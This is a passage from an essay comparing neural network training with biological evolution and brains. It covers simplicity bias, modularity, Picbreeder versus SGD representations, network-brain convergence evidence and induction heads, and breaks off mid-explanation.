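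The limit on an outcome's probability applies when there are many more inputs than outcomes and the rules connecting them are short. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks qualify, because the rule, which is to put the weights into the network and run it, stays short however many weights there are. Some outcomes are much rarer than their simplicity allows, but *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) argues that these outcomes can't make up much of the total probability.

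### Symmetry without an advantage

Many proteins work in clusters of units that stick together. *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) analysed 34,287 of these clusters from a public database and measured each cluster's complexity by how many different kinds of contact surface it needs. The common six-unit clusters were simple and highly symmetric, far more so than possible six-unit arrangements as a whole.

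Natural selection could explain the result if symmetry is useful to proteins, so Johnston and colleagues simulated evolution in a case where symmetry had no advantage. Each genome described a set of square tiles with sticky edges, which assembled themselves into a shape. Fitness depended only on the number of tiles in the shape and was highest at 16. There are 13,079,255 shapes of that size. The 17 most symmetric made up about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the population, roughly 230,000 times their share of all possible 16-tile shapes. A sample of 100 million random genomes, with no selection, predicted well how often each shape took over.

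A common variant can spread through a population before a rare and possibly better one appears. Natural RNA seems to show this effect. Johnston and colleagues took 40,554 functional 30-letter sequences from a database and found only 17,603 of the roughly 3 million possible bond patterns. The frequency of a pattern in nature had a correlation of 0.71 with its frequency among random sequences. For 100-letter molecules, with the patterns grouped into broad shapes, the correlation was 0.92.

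The same thing is harder to show for whole animals. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* found simplicity bias in biomorphs, the computer-drawn creatures that Richard Dawkins invented to illustrate evolution, but acknowledges that real development is much harder to analyse than RNA folding and provides much less data. Johnston and colleagues also expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on many genes, because a population already contains plenty of variation in those traits for selection to act on.

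### Random weights and trained weights

Training also tends to produce simple solutions. This could be because gradient descent is biased towards them, or because most weight settings that fit the data give simple solutions. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested these explanations by comparing SGD with a method that draws weights at random and keeps only the networks that classify every training example correctly.

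In the main experiment, networks learned from 10,000 images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers trained a network from a random start, stopped when it made no mistakes on those images, and recorded its answers on 100 new ones. They repeated this a million times. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, ways to label 100 images as odd or even, and a network of this size could in principle produce any of them while fitting the training data.

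Mingard and colleagues sampled a million sets of answers from a formula that is exact for infinitely wide networks, because drawing random weights until a network got all 10,000 images right would take far too long. The same few dozen labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the results under both SGD and this random sampling. For most of these labellings, the probabilities under the two methods differed by less than a factor of ten. SGD got 1.88 per cent of the new images wrong on average, compared with 1.61 per cent for random sampling.

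Results were broadly similar with other network designs, other variants of gradient descent, and data including film reviews and photographs of clothes. Mingard and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple solutions comes mainly from how weights map to behaviour, and that SGD makes only smaller adjustments to it. Johnston and colleagues cite this as support for their account of evolution, but the support is not fully independent because Ard Louis is an author of both papers.

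The tasks were small, with only two possible answers. The formula for random sampling describes a limit in which a network's features never change, so the match may be worse for networks that depend more on learning good features. Mingard and colleagues mention work by Wenzel and colleagues, who found larger differences when they sampled networks of ordinary width.

If the result holds more widely, evolution and gradient descent share a bias towards simplicity. But blind guessing has the same bias, so this is weak evidence that the two processes are alike. The result also covers only a network's outputs, because Mingard and colleagues counted two networks as the same if they gave the same 100 answers, whatever happened inside them.

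### Why living things have modules

A system is *modular* if it consists of parts that work largely independently, as the heart and the eye do. Modularity makes a system easier to understand and change, but simulated evolution towards a fixed goal usually doesn't produce it. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular designs are far more numerous and usually perform better. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is nearly always some new connection between modules that brings a small improvement.

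The evolved electronic circuit that an engineer refused to analyse may have been tangled because it evolved towards a single, unchanging goal, rather than because evolution always produces tangled designs.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon changed the goal while networks were evolving. For example, a circuit with two pairs of inputs might first have to report whether both pairs contain a mismatch, and later whether at least one pair does. Both goals require the circuit to check each pair, but they combine the results differently. According to *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, networks evolving under goals of this kind developed a module for each shared sub-goal. When the goal changed, they adapted quickly by rewiring the connections between modules.

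There is some evidence for this in nature, where bacteria that live in changing environments tend to have more modular metabolisms than those in stable ones. But according to *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the effect appears only when goals change at certain rates, and it does not appear in some types of network. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated hosts and parasites with alternating targets and found no increase in modularity under any settings. It is also unclear how often natural environments change so regularly.

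In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) proposed a simpler cause of modularity, which is that every connection in a living network uses resources. They simulated evolution, rewarding networks both for performing well and for using few resources on connections. These networks were significantly more modular than networks selected for performance alone, and they adapted better to new conditions.

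*Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* suggests that modularity can also evolve without changing goals or a connection cost. An animal's liver and skin cells share one genome but need different genes to be active. Modules help the genome gain a new pattern of gene activity without disrupting the old ones.

### Which of these pressures training has

Ordinary training does not penalize a network for each connection it uses. The closest equivalent is *weight decay*, a common addition to training that steadily pulls weights towards zero. It in effect penalizes the square of each weight, which can have the opposite effect from a penalty per connection. Suppose ten inputs carry the same signal. A neuron can receive it through one connection with a weight of 1 or through ten with weights of 0.1. Using ten connections makes a per-connection penalty ten times larger but the weight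 decay penalty ten times smaller.

Training includes something like changing goals. One batch of text may contain recipes and the next computer code, and both require grammar and counting. But the batches change at every step while the overall loss function stays fixed, so it's doubtful whether this is the kind of change that worked for Kashtan and Alon.

Specialisation seems to be the closest match. A language model has to write French in one conversation and Python in another with the same weights, much as one genome has to work in both liver and skin cells. This is some reason to expect large models that do many things to contain modules, and less reason to expect modules in a small network that does one thing.

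### The same picture from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small evolved and trained networks that each do one thing and produce the same output. Such a comparison is rarely possible. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program mutated the networks that generated them to make the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding. The site had no overall target, and visitors found thousands of recognisable images among mostly shapeless blobs.

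Each network produces one picture. It takes a point's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour at that point. Every neuron also has a level of activity at each point, so researchers can display that activity as a picture too and see everything the network does.

Kumar and colleagues chose three Picbreeder pictures: a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Picbreeder's networks have irregular layouts that grew one neuron or connection at a time, and SGD got stuck when the researchers tried it on the skull's layout. They therefore converted each evolved network into one with ordinary layers that computes the same function. They gave this new layout random weights and trained it on all 65,536 points of the picture for 100,000 steps. The trained networks reproduced the pictures almost perfectly.

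The two kinds of network look very different inside. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained skull network, the neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides don't match until the final layer.

The researchers also varied one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull, one weight widens the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved apple, one weight swings the stem. Changing weights in the trained skull and butterfly mostly distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. In the trained apple, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem.

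Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because the network handles one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, through several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because things that ought to be independent affect each other. They call the opposite a *unified factored representation* and compare it to clean software that defines each function once and reuses it. They hypothesise that networks trained towards a fixed objective, perhaps including large language models, tend to be fractured and entangled.

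### How much three pictures can show

Three pictures are a small sample, and Kumar and colleagues judge them by eye rather than with a numerical measure. But they published the results of varying every weight, so readers can check whether the examples are fair. Clune, Stanley and a colleague had also found in 2018 that well-organised networks were common on Picbreeder.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network was well organised in a way that individual neurons don't reveal. They redrew the skull's activity along its main directions of variation and found it only slightly tidier. Changing weights in random combinations still produced distortions in the trained network and orderly changes in the evolved one. They also trained networks with a more standard type of neuron and saw similar disorder.

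The selection process is a bigger problem for the comparison. Picbreeder visitors chose among mutated offspring, so a network whose mutations gave interesting pictures was more likely to have descendants that people kept. In effect, visitors selected networks for responding well to changes in their weights, which is what Kumar and colleagues then tested. The loss used in SGD did not reward that property, because it depended only on the finished picture. People also like symmetry, which appeared in the skull's ancestry long before anything resembling a skull, and later pictures inherited it.

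The experiment therefore doesn't compare evolution in general with gradient descent. In 2011 Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing which images to breed. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that they were fractured too. Kumar and colleagues accept that the open-ended search may matter more than the choice between evolution and SGD. That possibility is consistent with the simulations in which a fixed goal destroyed modularity.

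*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can judge images. The skull they bred was less fractured than the one from SGD, and changing its network's weights altered the image fairly smoothly. But the network's parts didn't correspond neatly to features such as a mouth opening. The cause of the difference remains uncertain, according to the paper, because the skulls differed from the start and the network layout grew in one case and was fixed in the other.

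### Can gradient descent do better?

Two later papers suggest that gradient descent can also find orderly solutions. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that it does so on Picbreeder images when the network's depth and number of connections fall within a narrow range.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, a paper whose authors include Stanley and Lehman from the original study, instead changed the loss. They added a second network that tries to compress the activity of the first and then reconstruct it. In one version, it had to squeeze each neuron's picture of the butterfly through just two numbers. The main network then trained on

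$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the errors in reconstruction count. Regular patterns are easier to compress, so the main network now had a reason to produce them. Its neurons became visibly more regular, while the butterfly stayed nearly the same.

The method also helped with division in arithmetic that wraps around at 97. A network learning this task usually memorises its training examples quickly but masters new ones only much later, a pattern researchers call *grokking*. Mastering new examples took about 79,000 steps in a typical run with weight decay, and about a twelfth as many with the best version of the method. These figures count only the main network's steps, not those used to train the second network.

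Grokking is also evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis. Even without the second network, gradient descent with weight decay eventually found a highly regular solution to the arithmetic, although the objective was fixed and no one chose among variants.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues rely mostly on odd failures as evidence. In three trials, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers every time but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 did not make that mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's image generator could draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. We would expect these failures if a model used separate mechanisms for the same task, but a model that had seen too few examples might fail in the same way.

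Kumar and colleagues also say that a failure can disappear while the fracture remains, as in the perfect skull. That is possible, but then better behaviour can't refute the hypothesis, so researchers have to test it by looking inside the models. Some evidence of this kind comes from studies of a network trained on the board game Othello, which found many narrow rules for particular positions instead of the general rules of the game. Polysemantic neurons may be another sign of entanglement, although superposition can explain them without any fracture.

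A network's internal order could matter in practice by affecting how well the network learns new things. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) compares pairs of networks that produce identical pictures, and concludes that networks with unified factored representations lose less of what they have already learned when they are trained on something new. If this advantage also holds in large models, developers would have a practical reason to care about internal order even when two models perform equally well.

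### Biology's elegance and the skull

The skull is a problem for Olah's view, because a simple rule produced a trained network with intricate structure that isn't worth close study. Much of that structure is an accident of how training matched one set of colours. The simplicity results don't solve this problem, because a network can compute simple answers in a messy way.

Olah's own examples are a reason not to generalise from the skull. Gradient descent also had a fixed objective when it produced the orderly wiring of the curve detectors. But the image networks containing those detectors were trained on a huge variety of photographs, in which curves occur at every angle, while the skull network had to reproduce only one picture, and treating the picture's two sides alike did not help. The detectors are not quite unified in Kumar and colleagues' sense, though, because each angle has its own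 copy of the wiring.

To help settle the matter, Kumar and colleagues propose training one network to draw two skulls, then four, then eight, and so on. If the two sides of a skull start to share wiring as the number grows, the disorder came mostly from training on a single picture. If the network keeps adding separate mechanisms, a catalogue of the parts in a large model might contain thousands of slightly different versions of the same part.

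## Do artificial networks and brains arrive at the same representations?

Networks that learn from millions of photographs keep developing some of the same features as one another, and a few of these features also occur in animals' brains. Olah used to think that artificial networks resembled brains only superficially. He changed his mind because he and his colleagues kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in animals, and in his 2021 note he calls the connection very deep.

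A *representation* is the activity that an input produces in a network's artificial units or a brain's neurons. Two systems might share individual features, hold the same information spread over many units, or match only in which inputs produce similar activity. Researchers test these possibilities in different ways, and the results are not all consistent.

### Units that turned up twice

Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex of cats and found many that responded to an edge or bar at a particular angle. The usual mathematical description of such a neuron is a *Gabor filter*, a small striped patch that fades towards its borders. Image networks trained on photographs learn very similar filters in their first layer. *Zoom In* treats this as common knowledge. Slightly deeper layers contain curve detectors, which neuroscientists had also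 found in monkeys.

Networks and brains both develop edge filters, but this is weak evidence that they learn in the same way. In 1996 Olshausen and Field looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild any small piece of a natural photograph, using only a few patterns at a time. They also got edge filters, without training anything to recognise objects. Edges are so common in photographs that many methods find them. Brains also develop these filters partly without learning from images, since Hubel and Wiesel found some neurons tuned to particular angles in kittens that had never seen patterns of light.

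More abstract units in artificial networks have a counterpart in the human brain. In 2005 Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported recordings from electrodes that doctors had placed in the brains of epilepsy patients for medical reasons. One patient had a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Neuroscientists call such neurons *concept cells*.

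Olah and his colleagues found something similar in CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with captions. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he describes a Spider-Man unit that responds to photographs, drawings and a picture of the written name. A unit for yellow also responds to the words "lemon" and "banana". Olah says in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024) that every network of this type the team examined had a unit for Donald Trump, while only some had one for Obama or Clinton. He suggests this is because people talked about Trump so much.

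CLIP was trained to match pictures with words, so units that respond to both are less surprising in CLIP than they would be in a network trained only on pictures. CLIP also misidentifies labeled objects that a person would still recognize. When OpenAI's researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty.

### A feature found in networks first

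Researchers can easily overrate matches between networks and brains that they notice after the fact. InceptionV1, the image network that Olah studied, has about 10,000 neurons, and neuroscientists have described many kinds of cell. Anyone who compares two lists that long will find some matches. People also recognise familiar kinds of cell more readily than unfamiliar ones, and they rarely count the units that match nothing. Predicting a feature before anyone knows whether brains have it avoids most of these problems.

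The best candidate for such a prediction is the *high-low frequency detector*. It responds when one side of a small region contains fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred, as when a hummingbird's feathers are in focus against a hazy background. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), an article from Olah's group, describes fifteen of these neurons in one layer of InceptionV1, each tuned to a different direction. Each combines signals from two groups of earlier neurons, with those for fine textures on one side and those for coarse textures on the other. Three other networks with different designs also have these detectors, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way from input to output.

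Nobody on the team had expected such a feature. Some neuroscientists told them it might be worth looking for in animals, and *Zoom In* repeated the suggestion in March 2020. The paper added that discovering a feature in networks and then finding it in biology would be extremely strong evidence that different systems learn the same features.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) then found the feature, or something close to it, in mice. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, they tested how much an image can change without losing a neuron's response. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording from thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained artificial networks to predict each neuron's responses and used these networks to design twenty images per neuron. The images were meant to be as different from one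 another as possible while each producing at least 85 per cent of the neuron's strongest response. When the same mice saw the images, the responses averaged about 75 per cent of the strongest.

Many neurons divided their part of the visual field in two. They responded when one side contained a fixed pattern and the other contained almost any piece of a particular texture. In 77 per cent of the 1,200 neurons the researchers analysed for this, the flexible side preferred finer detail than the fixed side. The researchers also tested the model neurons on pictures of birds in which stripes replaced both the bird and its background. Nearly all the model neurons responded most to a picture containing a boundary, whereas simulations of the classical edge-detecting cells mostly preferred plain stripes.

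The features in these images are unlikely to be mere artifacts of the artificial network that generated them. The real neurons responded much as predicted, networks with a different design produced similar images, and the simulated classical cells did not show the same preference for finer detail on one side.

Ding and colleagues say that the mouse neurons closely parallel the high-low frequency detectors. This is the best single piece of evidence for a shared feature, though I think it falls short of the standard that *Zoom In* set. The prediction didn't specify an animal, a brain area or how common the neurons should be, so if mice had lacked them, researchers could still have looked for them in monkeys. The match is also incomplete, because the network's detectors treat their two sides almost symmetrically, while the two sides of a mouse neuron differ in how much change they tolerate.

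### Predicting a brain from a network

Comparing units one at a time misses information that is spread over many of them. A *brain-prediction score* avoids this by asking how well a network's activity predicts recordings from a brain. Researchers usually calculate it in four steps:

1. They present the same pictures or sentences to the network and to an animal or person, and record the activity of both.
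2. Using most of the items, they find the weighted sum of the network's units that best reproduces each neuron's responses.
3. They use those weights to predict the responses to the remaining items, and measure the correlation between prediction and recording.
4. They divide by the highest correlation that the noise in the recordings allows.

For one neuron, let $y$ be the list of its responses and let $X$ be a table with a row for each picture and a column for each unit. A common way to choose the weights $w$ is

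$$w = \arg\min_w \; \|y - Xw\|^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

The second term discourages large weights. Testing on held-out pictures matters because, with 1,000 units and 500 pictures, a weighted sum can usually reproduce any responses perfectly, even random ones. Suppose the correlation on held-out pictures is 0.6. If the neuron's responses are so variable that a perfect model would reach only 0.8, the corrected score is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. The square of this score, about 56 per cent, is the share of the explainable variation that the network accounts for.

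Yamins and colleagues (2014) made this kind of score influential. They recorded from two visual areas while macaques looked at 5,760 pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They then compared the recordings with a network that was built to recognise objects in other pictures and had not been trained on brain data. The network's last layer accounted for almost half of the explainable variation in the inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects. A middle layer best predicted V4, an earlier visual area. Among the networks they compared, those better at recognising objects also tended to predict the neurons' responses better.

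Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) extended the method to language. They tested 43 models against brain recordings from people who had read or listened to sentences and stories. The best models accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in two of the three data sets. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict brain activity better, which the researchers took as a sign that the brain's language areas are also predicting what comes next. But networks with random weights already accounted for a fair part of the explainable variation.

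If both trends had continued, today's far better models would be far more like brains, but the evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues (2025) compared language models of up to 65 billion weights with the brain scans and eye movements of people reading. Larger models matched the human data better, while further training to follow instructions made little difference.

However, a larger model also has more units in each layer, which makes it easier to fit a weighted sum of them to the brain data. When AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in models of eight sizes, size no longer reliably predicted the score. The score rose as the models learned grammar, but was less closely related to the knowledge and reasoning they continued to acquire. Once models predicted words better than people do, further improvement in prediction no longer brought them closer to the brain.

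One explanation is that the recordings come mainly from areas that handle the form of language, while people reason largely with other parts of the brain. A model could then become more like those other parts without changing its score. Results for vision also suggest that the score doesn't capture everything. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) compared over 600 image networks and found that larger ones kept getting closer to people's choices in recognition tasks, although their match with neurons levelled off.

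### What a high score can miss

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers and colleagues (2022) argue that a network can predict neural responses well even if it processes images differently from the brain. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and texture are correlated. A network that relied on texture could therefore predict responses in a brain that relied on shape, and a score based on those photographs would not reveal the difference.

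Geirhos and colleagues (2019) separated shape from texture with pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, and a standard image network chose it about 22 per cent of the time. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to test models with experiments like this, which vary one property and hold the others fixed. They say the networks of the time explained almost none of the results that psychologists had obtained this way.

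In a published reply, DiCarlo, Yamins, Schrimpf and others accepted that the models fail many such tests, but argued that no rival theory that works on actual images does better. They proposed adding the psychologists' experiments to the tests used on every model. Some of the failures have also turned out to be limited to particular networks. In 2023 Google researchers reported that an image network with 22 billion weights chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that networks can see shapes, but the main objection remains, because the score on ordinary photographs did not expose the problem.

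**Scores for language** have simpler weaknesses. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three data sets Schrimpf and colleagues had used, focusing mainly on one in which people read short passages in a brain scanner. The scanner measures blood flow, which changes over several seconds, so neighbouring sentences produce similar readings whatever they mean. The earlier analysis had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so a test sentence often had its neighbours in the training set, and anything that identified those neighbours could predict the reading.

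To show how much this mattered, Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that encoded only which sentences were close together in the same passage. It outperformed the language models. When they instead held out whole passages, a sentence's length and its position in the passage explained the scores of untrained networks. Those two features and the meanings of individual words together accounted for most of what a trained model could predict.

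AlKhamissi and colleagues used stricter tests and still found that the models' scores rose during training, so the match isn't only an artefact. But the models fell well short of accounting for all the explainable variation, which suggests that the nearly perfect scores of 2021 were too high.

A more convincing reply comes from experiments that use a model to control brain activity. Tuckute and colleagues (2024) fitted a language model to five people's brain responses to 1,000 six-word sentences. They then used it to find new sentences that should strongly raise or lower activity in the language areas, and these had the expected effect in people whose data weren't used to fit the model. The sentences were all the same length, so length can't explain the effect. Ding and colleagues succeeded in a similar test with images they designed for mice. Successful control shows that a model has captured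 something that drives the neurons, although the model and the brain may still compute it differently.

### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons in a brain region next to the hippocampus. As a rat crosses a room, each one becomes active at places that form a lattice of equilateral triangles on the floor. In 2018 two groups trained artificial networks to track their position from their speed and direction, and reported units with grid-like activity. This suggested that brains have grid cells because any system that learns to track its position will develop a grid.

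Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than ten thousand such networks with different settings. Nearly all of them learned the task, but few developed grids. Whether grids appeared depended mostly on how the researchers represented the correct position. Grids did not appear when the network's target was plain coordinates, but they did when it was the activity of artificial *place cells*, each active in one area and suppressed in a ring around it. The width of these areas also set the spacing of the grid. Real place cells vary in width and often respond in several areas, and when the researchers made the artificial ones vary in this way, the grids tended to disappear.

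The reason is mathematical. A target with an active centre and a suppressed ring favours patterns that repeat at one particular distance. The simplest such pattern is a set of stripes, and three sets of stripes at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular lattice:

$$g(x) = \cos(k_1 \cdot x) + \cos(k_2 \cdot x) + \cos(k_3 \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is a position on the floor, and $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are arrows of equal length that set the direction and spacing of the stripes. The function is highest where the crests of all three sets of stripes meet.

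Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked out this theory, replied in 2022 that grids appear exactly when the theory predicts them. They argued that a result isn't fragile if its conditions are known. This defends their account of the networks, but the original explanation, that the task alone leads to grids, is still wrong. Explaining the brain's grid cells this way would require separate evidence that the brain uses targets of the required shape. The modellers also knew what a grid cell looks like before they started, so they could tell which settings gave the right answer. Olah's team had no such guide when they came across high-low frequency detectors.

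A better explanation is still possible despite the dispute. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks without artificial place cells, rewarding them instead for certain general properties of a good position code. The networks developed grids with several different spacings, as rats do.

### Do networks converge with one another?

*Convergence* occurs when separate systems independently arrive at similar structures. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging on one shared representation of reality as they improve, even when one network learns only from pictures and another only from text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things, since under the hypothesis pictures and text are different shadows of the same world.

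"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to arrive at similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are better able to find the best representation, if there is one. Networks are also biased toward simple solutions, which narrows the options further. Olah gives a similar explanation on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He suggests that concepts such as "line" and "dog" may be natural ways to divide up the world, and so the most economical ones for any system, but he calls this wild speculation from only a few data points.

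Huh and colleagues tested the idea with 1,024 pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions with a language model, then counted how many of the ten neighbours were the same. Better language models matched the image networks more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. They left open whether 0.16 is a strong match with a lot of noise or a weak match.

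Other measures compare the whole arrangement of the pictures instead of only near neighbours. They also seemed to show convergence, until Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two faults in the comparison. The first involves width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each picture. When the lists contain several thousand numbers and there are only about a thousand pictures, these measures show some similarity even between random lists, and more as the lists get longer. The second involves depth, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 24 layers each produce 576 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models produce more. Larger models are both wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge just because of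 their size.

The correction is to shuffle the captions, so that a photograph of a lighthouse might be paired with a description of a sandwich, and to repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. If $\tau$ is the level that only 5 per cent of the shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

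$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\, 0\right)$$

With made-up figures, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if $\tau$ is 0.5, and stays close to 0.6 if $\tau$ is 0.01.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of language and image models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure of the whole arrangement, and they found no systematic rise in similarity with size. The correlation stayed near 0.85 on the measure of shared neighbours. The models became more alike in which items they placed close together, but not in how far apart they placed them. For example, two models might both place a wolf closer to a dog than to a chair, but differ in how much closer.

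Gröger and colleagues call their weaker version the Aristotelian hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the original rather than a refutation, because a complete match would also preserve neighbours. They add that their results don't prove convergence either, because no measure of similarity has a natural scale.

A later paper, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), suggests that some large-scale structure is shared too. It compares both near neighbours and a skeleton of links that connects all the items. Larger image models generally agreed more with language models on both, as long as the test did not require distances to match closely. When shared links also had to be close in length, agreement fell to between 5 and 6 per cent. Requiring a close match in similarity instead gave almost the same result. The models therefore seem to share a rough pattern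 of connections but very little of the exact geometry.

### Is it only the data?

Networks might form the same representations because they learned from the same material. The pictures and text on the internet both reflect what people find worth photographing or describing, and it is hard to explain the units that respond to Donald Trump any other way. *Zoom In* found curve detectors both in networks trained on photographs of places and in those trained on photographs of objects, but people took both sets with similar cameras.

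Experiments that vary the training data suggest that it strongly affects how closely a network matches the brain. Conwell and colleagues (2024) compared 224 image networks with scans of people's visual cortex. Networks with very different designs and training tasks predicted the scans about equally well, and the choice of training pictures made the largest consistent difference. Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one network on ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. The version trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, though larger size and longer training also improved the match.

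Networks learn the structure of whatever part of reality their data covers. They can't all be converging on reality as a whole, since satellite images are records of reality too. An image network resembles a human brain partly because both have learned from human-scale scenes, where objects have edges and stand in front of other things.

The mice's neurons had formed before the experimenters showed them any photographs, so a shared data set can't explain a feature they have in common with InceptionV1. The feature could instead arise in both because boundaries between fine and coarse texture are informative in almost any natural scene. A common environment is therefore a good explanation for shared simple visual features, while a common data set better explains units that represent celebrities.

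### Convergent evolution as a parallel

Biologists face a similar problem when two species share a trait, which may come from a common ancestor or have evolved separately in each. Dolphins and bats, for example, evolved echolocation independently. In his 2021 note, Olah compares this with the same features forming in many networks, since in both cases an optimising process reaches the same result several times.

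He also points out where the parallel is weak. The famous examples of convergent evolution are abilities, such as flight, whereas features are internal parts, more like a chemical that two species evolved independently. Two networks that develop the same circuit have in effect ended up with the same code, which he compares to the same mutation arising twice.

Biology has examples of that as well. Echolocating bats and toothed whales, including dolphins, share several changes in prestin, a protein that helps the inner ear detect high-pitched sound, although their common ancestor did not echolocate. But convergence is often coarser. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens and a retina, because few other arrangements can form a sharp image. Optics did not determine the wiring, however. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run in front of the cells that detect light and leave through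 a blind spot, while in octopuses they run behind those cells and there is no blind spot. Networks that share neighbours but not distances look more like the eyes than like prestin.

Octopus and human eyes aren't fully independent, since both develop with the help of related genes that their common ancestor already had. Convolutional networks aren't fully independent of brains either, because their design is partly based on Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, in which simple detectors feed into more complex ones. When such a network develops units like those in the visual cortex, part of the resemblance comes from its design rather than its training. A match between a brain and a network whose design owes nothing to neuroscience would be better evidence of convergence.

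### A workspace in language models

Systems can also be organised alike even when their individual features differ. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues reported a workspace-like structure in language models. The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s as an account of consciousness. According to the theory, many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel, mostly unconsciously. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all of these processes can use it. That would explain why someone who consciously notices a red light can brake, mention it and remember it later.

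A transformer broadcasts information by design, because all its layers read from and add to one common channel. Broadcasting alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to work like a brain. It would be stronger evidence if the channel gave privileged access to a few items and left the rest to separate processes, since engineers don't build that in.

A model and a brain could have workspaces organised in much the same way and still represent different things in them. To show that the representations match, researchers would need comparisons like those for single features and shared neighbours.

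Having a workspace is also not enough to show that a model is conscious. That would follow only if global workspace theory is true and the right organisation is sufficient for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Philosophers dispute the second condition, and a test in human volunteers, published in 2025 by a consortium that included supporters of the theory, raised doubts about the first. The theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture disappeared from view, but the recordings mostly did not show one.

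## Does training unfold like evolution or like growth?

A chick's heart begins to beat on about the second day in the egg, and nearly every chick passes through the same stages in the same order. Evolution has no set timing or order. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in 1989 that if the history of life restarted from an early point, small accidents would lead to quite different animals. Biologists call this dependence on earlier accidents *contingency*.

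Researchers can train a network many times, although they can't rerun the history of life. If training resembles the growth of an embryo, every run should pass through the same stages and end with much the same layout, but if it resembles evolution as Gould saw it, the runs should diverge.

### A circuit that forms in a short window

The best-known stage in training involves *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. An *induction head* works with a head in an earlier layer to continue patterns from earlier in the text. The earlier head marks each piece of text with the piece before it. If "Mrs Dursley" has already appeared and the model reaches "Mrs" again, the induction head finds the piece marked with "Mrs" and makes that piece, "Dursley", more likely to come next. This works for any repeated pair, even a random one, so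 it is a simple way of learning from a prompt.

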